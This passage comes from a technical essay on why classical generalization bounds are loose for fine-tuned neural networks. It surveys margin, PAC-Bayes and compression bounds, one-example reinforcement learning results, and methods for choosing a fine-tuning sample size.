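O'Neill and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. LoRA trained 3% to 13% as many weights, so its VC bound is correspondingly smaller. Full fine-tuning still reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, though the difference was usually small, as LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement. The bounds allow a larger class to do better because it contains better classifiers, but they give no reason to expect this when the sample size is so far below what either class requires.

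More fine-tuning data doesn't always improve performance. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), LLaMA-3 models improved as the fine-tuning set grew from 60 to 240 entries, then often got worse as it grew towards 1,920. The entries were grouped by how well the model already knew them, so they weren't the random draws from the task that the theorem requires.

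Studies also disagree on whether to repeat examples or collect new ones. O'Neill and colleagues found that replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B trained on long worked solutions. With the number of training steps fixed, fewer examples and more passes gave higher scores on hard mathematics and science questions in every setting. The two results may be compatible, because the first concerns loss and the second correct answers. In the first study, loss also diverged from the judge's scores, starting to rise after about two passes while the scores held steady or improved up to eight.

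### One training example

Reinforcement learning can need even fewer labels. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. These are its percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on the harder AIME 2024 competition:

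| Training examples | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 74.0 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 17.9 |
| 16 | 71.6 | 16.7 |
| 1,209 | 75.2 | 18.8 |
| 7,500 | 75.4 | 20.4 |

With 500 problems, chance alone moves a score by about two points, so one example did about as well as 7,500 on MATH500. Each score is the best that the model reached on that benchmark at any point in training, so the scores are somewhat inflated. The experimenters found the single example by training on all 1,209 and ranking them. Most other single examples they tried still brought the model to between 64% and 74%, so the ranking mattered less than one might expect. The main exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer and one that was too hard.

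The gain was smaller for other models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500 with one example, but only to 43.2% with 1,209 examples.

The example in the table is an easy problem about wind pressure on a sail. Before training on it, the model already got most of the way, and 58% of its attempts ended in 12.7, which is correct to one decimal, although the official answer was 12.8. When Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced the answer with 929725, a number the model almost never produces, training still raised the MATH500 score to 64.4%. Rewarding varied outputs without using any answer gave 63.4%, so most of the gain didn't come from the label. For some examples, the gain may have come mainly from teaching the model to present its answers in the expected format. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that format accounts for a similarly large part of the gain from the full data set.

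The example count also leaves out the model's own attempts. Training sampled 1,024 attempts per step, so the model had made about 1.9 million attempts at the same problem by its best checkpoint. One correct answer can't contain enough information to pick out a good solver of 500 varied problems from all the functions a network with 1.5 billion weights can compute, so most of the ability must have been there after pretraining.

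*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked even better.

Some of this ability may come from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether models can complete a benchmark problem from only part of its text, and found strong signs that the pretraining data of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 contained such problems, probably from the web. Qwen2.5-Math belongs to the same family, and MATH500 is one of the benchmarks in question. If the pretraining text contained the target problems, even a frozen network would depend on the target sample, which the theorem's second stage doesn't allow. A small number of fine-tuning examples would also no longer measure how much target data the learner used.

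## Why the bounds are loose for neural networks, and which bounds are tighter

The Qwen3 model with 30.5 billion weights improved with 5,000 examples, but the VC formula requires about 10¹⁵ times as many. Loose constants and logarithms explain a factor of only about 700. The formula is also loose because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution and counts functions that training never produces. It counts every weight that fine-tuning may change, even if a few hundred bits could describe the change.

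### Constants and logarithms

For a linear head on 768 features, with ε = δ = 0.05, the formula requires 216 million examples. The VC dimension divided by ε² is only about 310,000. The constant in front of the formula multiplies this by 64, and 2·ln 240 multiplies it by another 11.

The textbook bounds for agnostic learning avoid the logarithm, but they leave the constant unspecified, so 310,000 is an optimistic estimate.

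Even with a constant of 1, the bound is far above the number of examples needed in practice. It gives two million examples for the probe on 5,120 features, which worked with 900, and 3 × 10¹⁶ for training all the weights of the Qwen3 model. A better proof can't lower the bound much, because every class H has tasks on which a learner needs on the order of VC(H)/ε² examples.

### Margins instead of dimensions

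Those hard tasks are unusual because their inputs come from a shattered set and their labels are nearly random. A good pretrained network tends to place examples with different labels far apart, and a bound can use that separation.

Rademacher complexity is a close relative of the Gaussian average that Maurer and colleagues used for shared representations, with random signs in place of numbers from a bell curve. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and give each of the m sample inputs a random sign σᵢ. The complexity is the best agreement that any function in the class reaches with these signs, on average,

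R = E[max over h of (1/m)·Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)].

For classifiers, it is near 0 if the class can't fit random labels and 1 if it can fit all of them.

Suppose a linear head computes the score w·x, where w and all inputs have length at most 1. The w that agrees best with the random signs points along the sum Σσᵢxᵢ, and its agreement is the length of that sum divided by m. The squared length averages at most m because the cross terms average to zero, so R is at most 1/√m, regardless of the number of features.

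The margin of an example is its score multiplied by its label. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a large one means a correct prediction with room to spare. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such head satisfies

er(h) ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2/(γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

If all training examples have a margin of at least 0.1, about 180,000 of them guarantee an error of at most 5%. With a margin of 0.5, 11,000 are enough. Both figures hold for any number of features. With 900 examples, the guaranteed error is at most 17% for a margin of 0.5 and 71% for a margin of 0.1, so a sample like the tool-calling probe's would need a very wide margin for the guarantee to be useful. The bound can also set a sample size before training, but only if one assumes the margin.

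Bounds of this kind exist for whole networks too. A typical one, by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, takes the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input), multiplies it by a distance between the trained weights and their starting values, and divides by γ√m. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, calculated two such bounds for networks of depth five with 1,024 units per layer. They trained each network to recognize handwritten digits until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

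As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell like 1/m^0.43. But the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, the distance grew like m^0.4, and the bounds grew like m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the test error by almost two thirds but raised the bounds nearly fivefold, whereas a VC bound shrinks with more data. Each training step used a single example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

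### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. These are the accuracies in percent, without the usual measures against overfitting:

| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
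|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

Nothing learned from random labels helps predict new ones, so the test accuracy is about 10%, the same as guessing. Yet training fitted the random labels almost perfectly, with the same settings and only somewhat more time. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

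The Rademacher complexity of these networks on real photographs must therefore be about 1, so a bound based on it allows any error. Measuring capacity on the actual inputs instead of the worst ones doesn't help if the class still includes every function the network can compute. Capacity also doesn't distinguish good architectures from bad ones, since all four networks can memorize the training set but their test accuracies range from 51% to 86%.

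With true labels, however, the same training procedure reaches different functions in the class. A natural remedy is to prove uniform convergence only for the functions that training reaches on real data.

### When even the smallest class is too large

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which this remedy fails completely. In the simplest case, each input has two parts. The first is a short vector that points in opposite directions for the labels +1 and −1. The second is noise, spread over many more coordinates than there are examples, with an average squared length of 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one training step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

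With 1,000 examples and about a million noise coordinates, the first part of a new input contributes 4 to the score in the right direction, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 1. The classifier is wrong only when the noise is more than four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

But the weights also contain the noise of every training example, which adds another 32 in the right direction on each of those examples. If we reverse the noise in all training examples and leave everything else unchanged, the noise contributes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. The noise is symmetric, so this mirrored data set is exactly as probable as the original.

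Uniform convergence requires a collection of data sets, with total probability at least 1 − δ, on which training error and true error are close for every classifier in the class. Let the class contain only the classifiers the algorithm learns from these data sets. If δ is at most 1/4, then with probability at least one half, a random data set and its mirror image are both in the collection. The classifier learned from the first has an error of 100% on the second but a true error near zero, so the two errors differ by almost 100 percentage points. The class can't be made smaller to avoid this, because it already contains only the algorithm's own outputs.

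Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each sphere had its own label. A network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units learned to tell the spheres apart using 4,000 to 65,000 examples, and its test error fell like 1/√m. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives a data set with the original distribution, and the network misclassified every point in it. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points. Their result doesn't cover training with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

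### Replies in defence of uniform convergence

In both examples, the gap is harmless because the classifier does badly on one peculiar sample but well in general. A learner needs protection against a classifier that does well on its sample and badly in general. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their proof wouldn't apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they argue that the existing methods are all two-sided in effect.

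*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a stand-in for the learned classifier. The classifier's true error is the stand-in's true error plus the difference between the two, and each part can be bounded separately. In the linear example, a possible stand-in is the classifier without its noise weights. It has few weights, so an ordinary bound covers it, and on new inputs it differs from the original only about 3 times in 100,000. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this stand-in and objected that uniform convergence can't carry its guarantee over to the original. Negrea and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the difference another way.

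For linear regression with more weights than examples, their stand-in is the solution the learner would have found if the labels had no noise. No one could compute it from the data, but the proof only requires that it exists. They corrected the first version of this result, and the proof now needs the same conditions on the inputs as the earlier work it builds on.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give a shorter argument in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* for why ordinary bounds on the gap between training error and true error fail. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, every classifier has a true error of at least 10%. A network that fits all of its training labels therefore has a gap of at least 10 points, however much data it is trained on.

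The classical theorem still holds, since uniform convergence is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution. But *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution, which is the question people ask about neural networks.

### Counting information instead of weights

The bound from counting 16-bit settings gave every setting an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. The shares needn't be equal. Before seeing the target examples, choose a prior P, which gives each classifier h a weight P(h) so that the weights add up to at most 1, and let the share of h be δ·P(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of a fixed h exceeds its training error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ·P(h) and solving for t shows that, with probability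 at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

er(h) ≤ êr(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that giving every classifier equal weight yields the textbook bound for a finite class. Unequal weights tighten the bound if the learner picks a classifier with a large weight.

A code gives such a prior. If it describes h in C bits, and no description is the beginning of another, then P(h) = 2^(−C) is allowed and ln(1/P(h)) = C·ln 2. At a tolerance of 0.05, each additional bit requires about 139 more examples. A sample of 5,000 is enough for about 32 bits, the size of two 16-bit weights. At a tolerance of 0.2, it is enough for 573 bits. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the training examples, the square root disappears, as it did in the realizable case, and 5,000 examples are enough for about 356 bits at a tolerance of 0.05.

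David McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem of 1998 extends this to a learner that returns a distribution Q over classifiers and draws one from it at random. Galanti and colleagues state it in the form

average er under Q ≤ average êr under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ))/(2(m − 1))).

The relative entropy KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from the prior P. It is about ten bits lower when Q is spread evenly over a thousand equally good settings than when Q is concentrated on one of them.

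Let Δ(h) be the amount by which the true error of h exceeds its training error, or zero if it doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality implies that exp(2(m − 1)Δ(h)²) averages at most m over random samples. This holds for every h, so it also holds after averaging over P. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the average over P is at most m/δ. The average of any quantity under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Applying this to 2(m − 1)Δ(h)² and taking a square root gives the theorem.

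### Pretrained weights as the prior

The prior can be anything that doesn't depend on the target examples. The reference point can therefore be a pretrained network, and the code has to describe only how the fine-tuned network differs from it. Without pretraining, the code would have to describe everything the network has learned about language. The two-stage learner is cruder, since it gives all the weight to one hypothesis class. Galanti and colleagues also extend PAC-Bayes to the source tasks, using a distribution over hypothesis classes instead of classifiers.

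In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) studied how long the description of a fine-tuned network is by training only a few numbers, which a fixed random map turns into changes to all the weights. For RoBERTa, a language model with over a hundred million weights, training 200 numbers reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same. The experiments also showed that pretraining lowers the number needed, and that larger models tend to need fewer after the same number of pretraining steps. The result for larger models agrees with the fine-tuning measurements, in which larger models did better with the same 5,000 examples.

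Even 200 trainable weights are a lot for a small sample. At 16 bits each, they take 3,200 bits, and the bound would need about 444,000 examples for a tolerance of 0.05. With MRPC's roughly 3,700 training pairs, the bound adds 55 percentage points to the training error. If five possible values per weight were enough, it would add about 21. The tighter bounds therefore use very few bits for each weight, as well as few trainable weights.

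### Compression bounds for image classifiers

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy gave the first error bounds below 100% for real neural networks. They guaranteed an error of at most 16.1% on a two-class version of the handwritten digits, for a network with random noise in its weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) instead bounded the error of compressed networks. Its ImageNet bound was 96.5% for a network compressed to 358 kilobytes, and the paper describes its bounds as far from tight.

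Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, combined a random map like the one in the RoBERTa experiment with coarse rounding. They calculated bounds both for networks trained from scratch and for networks pretrained on another set of images. The figures are upper limits on the error at 95% confidence:

| Target task | Training images | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained on |
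|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 11.6% | 9.0% | House numbers |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 32.8% | 28.2% | CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 58.2% | 35.1% | ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 94.6% | 81.3% | ImageNet |

Pretraining lowers every bound, because when a network starts close to a good solution, the change made in training has a shorter description. These bounds are among the few theorems that certify a numerical benefit from transfer for real networks. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, every bound rose to 100%, so the method can distinguish learning from memorizing, which capacity measures can't do.

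The bounds hold for the compressed network, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) emphasizes that they need not hold for the original. Compression also raises the training error. Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network for ImageNet to 46.3 kilobytes and got an error bound of about 94%. By the simple formula above, a description of that length adds about 32 points to the training error with 1.28 million images, so the compressed network must get well over half of its training images wrong. *Position* (2025), an audit of several such measures, objects more generally that a bound that relies on a compressed network's large training error may measure the compression scheme more than the original network. The audit also found that the relative entropy in these bounds hardly changes as the training set grows, although a good measure should reflect how much data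 there is.

We can also train on part of the target sample and use the result as the prior for the rest, which lowers the bound on CIFAR-10 error to 16.6%. Lotfi and colleagues show that this amounts to testing a trained network on held-out examples, and they don't regard it as an explanation of generalization.

None of these bounds can give the required sample size in advance, because the description length and the training error are known only after training.

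### Fine-tuned language models

In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for large language models, including 2-bit versions of Meta's LLaMA2. These bounds cover how well a model predicts the next token, not how well it does a task it was fine-tuned for. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) also works with next-token prediction loss, but replaces the number of weights with the number of entries a model uses in a dictionary of features.

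With 200,000 samples, its bound on the loss is 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B. Guessing all tokens with equal probability gives losses of 15.62 and 17.97 bits, and the models' measured losses are 7.37 and 6.43, so both bounds are closer to guessing than to the models' performance. Gemma-2B's bound drops below the guessing level at about 28,000 samples and GPT-2 Small's at about 55,000. The larger model needs fewer samples, as in the intrinsic-dimension experiments.

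The strongest result for fine-tuning is by Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program could check, on four kinds of task:

| Task | Training problems |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 |
| Programming | 504,885 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 |
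| Database queries | 2,544,390 |

They first used LoRA to train a large adapter without limiting its size. They then used this model as the teacher for a second one, whose weight changes depend on a small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The theorem's complexity penalty depends only on the length of the final model's description, however much capacity the search for it used. The second model kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its description was on average almost 15,000 times shorter.

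At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy on new problems was 9 to 51 points above the untuned model's measured accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the trained model's accuracy. A standard rank-1 LoRA adapter gave a vacuous bound for the same model.

For the mathematics problems, Zhu and colleagues report a penalty of 7 or 8 points for generalizing to new problems, which by their formula corresponds to an update of a few thousand bits, less than a kilobyte. For a company with 5,000 examples and an update of 3,000 bits, the same formula gives a penalty of about 52 points. The method therefore works with hundreds of thousands of examples, far more than the thousands that ordinary fine-tuning works with. It also covers only new problems from the same distribution, and nobody has yet compressed updates this far for much larger models without losing accuracy.

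The proof also requires the pretrained weights to be independent of the sampled problems. If Qwen3.5's pretraining data included the mathematics problems, as earlier Qwen models' data apparently included benchmark problems, the guarantee for that task would not strictly hold.

Changing only the prompt makes the description even shorter. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 332 bits, and with 900 examples the bound adds 36 points to the training error. If a language model serves as the prior and predicts the prompt at 3 bits per token, the description shrinks to 60 bits and the penalty to 16 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise argues that, with small samples, uninformative priors tend to give vacuous bounds and informative priors can tighten them.

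Another approach measures how much the trained model can change if one training example changes. Zhang and colleagues object that the standard measure, uniform stability, ignores the labels, so it is the same whether the model learns from real labels or memorizes random ones. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports tighter bounds than earlier provable ones of this type on a small synthetic problem, and extends its method to a hate-speech classification head on Google's Gemma-4-E2B.

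### Has standard theory already explained it?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that PAC-Bayes and the simple bound with a prior, both decades old, explain why large networks generalize. On this view, the size of the class doesn't matter, and a learner can generalize with a very flexible class if it prefers solutions with short descriptions. A polynomial of degree 150 with larger penalties on its higher terms behaves like a neural network in that it can fit pure noise but still finds a simple curve when the data follow one. Larger networks often compress better after training, which would explain why adding weights helps.

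Wilson cites the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 as evidence that the bounds can be tight, but that bound relies on part of the target data for its prior. Without that, Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, get 58.2%, or 35.1% with pretraining on ImageNet. The stronger evidence for Wilson's position is that the same bounds rise to 100% when the labels are shuffled.

Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that compression bounds are still an incomplete explanation. The classical theorems connect the size of a class to a guarantee without assuming which functions are likely. Compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions under the chosen code, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Whether they do depends on the problem and on the code, since a different code can give a simple function a long description and a complicated one a short description.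 They argue that calling the preference for short descriptions Occam's razor makes a substantive assumption look like a general rule of method.

The two sides disagree more about what an explanation must contain than about theorems. Even Wilson's dispute with Nagarajan and Kolter is narrower than it looks, because the two sides' results concern different classifiers. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous for the unmodified classifiers in their examples, while the successful bounds are for compressed or randomized networks. They suspect that compression removes the noise in the weights that makes uniform convergence fail. In their linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a small classifier with a good bound.

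Sterkenburg and colleagues have the stronger argument for choosing a sample size. The compression bound is a valid theorem about a trained network, but before training it gives a number only if we already believe that a short description exists.

### Bounds that can set a sample size in advance

Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, bound the loss of a linear head on a target task by comparing that task with a reference task, such as ImageNet, on the same pretrained network. The bound is the sum of the loss on the reference task, a term for the mismatch between the two tasks' labels, and a distance between their features. It is close to the measured loss, predicts well which pretrained model will do best after fine-tuning, and can be estimated without target labels. But it has no term for sample size, so it can help choose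 a model but not decide how many examples to collect.

Fixing the form of the update beforehand gives a sample size. If a user decides to train 1,000 numbers with five possible values each, the hypothesis class has 5^1000 members. The bound for finite classes requires about 1.3 million examples for an excess error of 0.05, compared with 3 × 10¹⁴ for all the weights of the Qwen3 model at 16 bits. Choosing among all prompts of 20 tokens requires about 190,000 examples. The excess error is measured against the best update or prompt of the chosen form, which may be worse than what full fine-tuning would find, and these sample sizes assume that the learner finds that best update or prompt.

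A guarantee can also leave the form open. Suppose the learner picks the network with the lowest sum of training error and description penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is then at most

er(h₀) + √((C₀·ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2m)) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where h₀ is any network fixed in advance and C₀ is the number of bits that describe its difference from the pretrained one. If a good network exists at 5,000 bits, about 740,000 examples bring the learner within 0.05 of it, and 46,000 bring it within 0.2.

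The unknown C₀ now plays the role that the class dimension d_max played for related tasks. Zhu and colleagues found updates of roughly this length for four kinds of task on one model. Someone with a fifth kind could assume a similar length and calculate m before collecting any labels. Like the choice of F, this is an assumption about how tasks are related, and it can be wrong.
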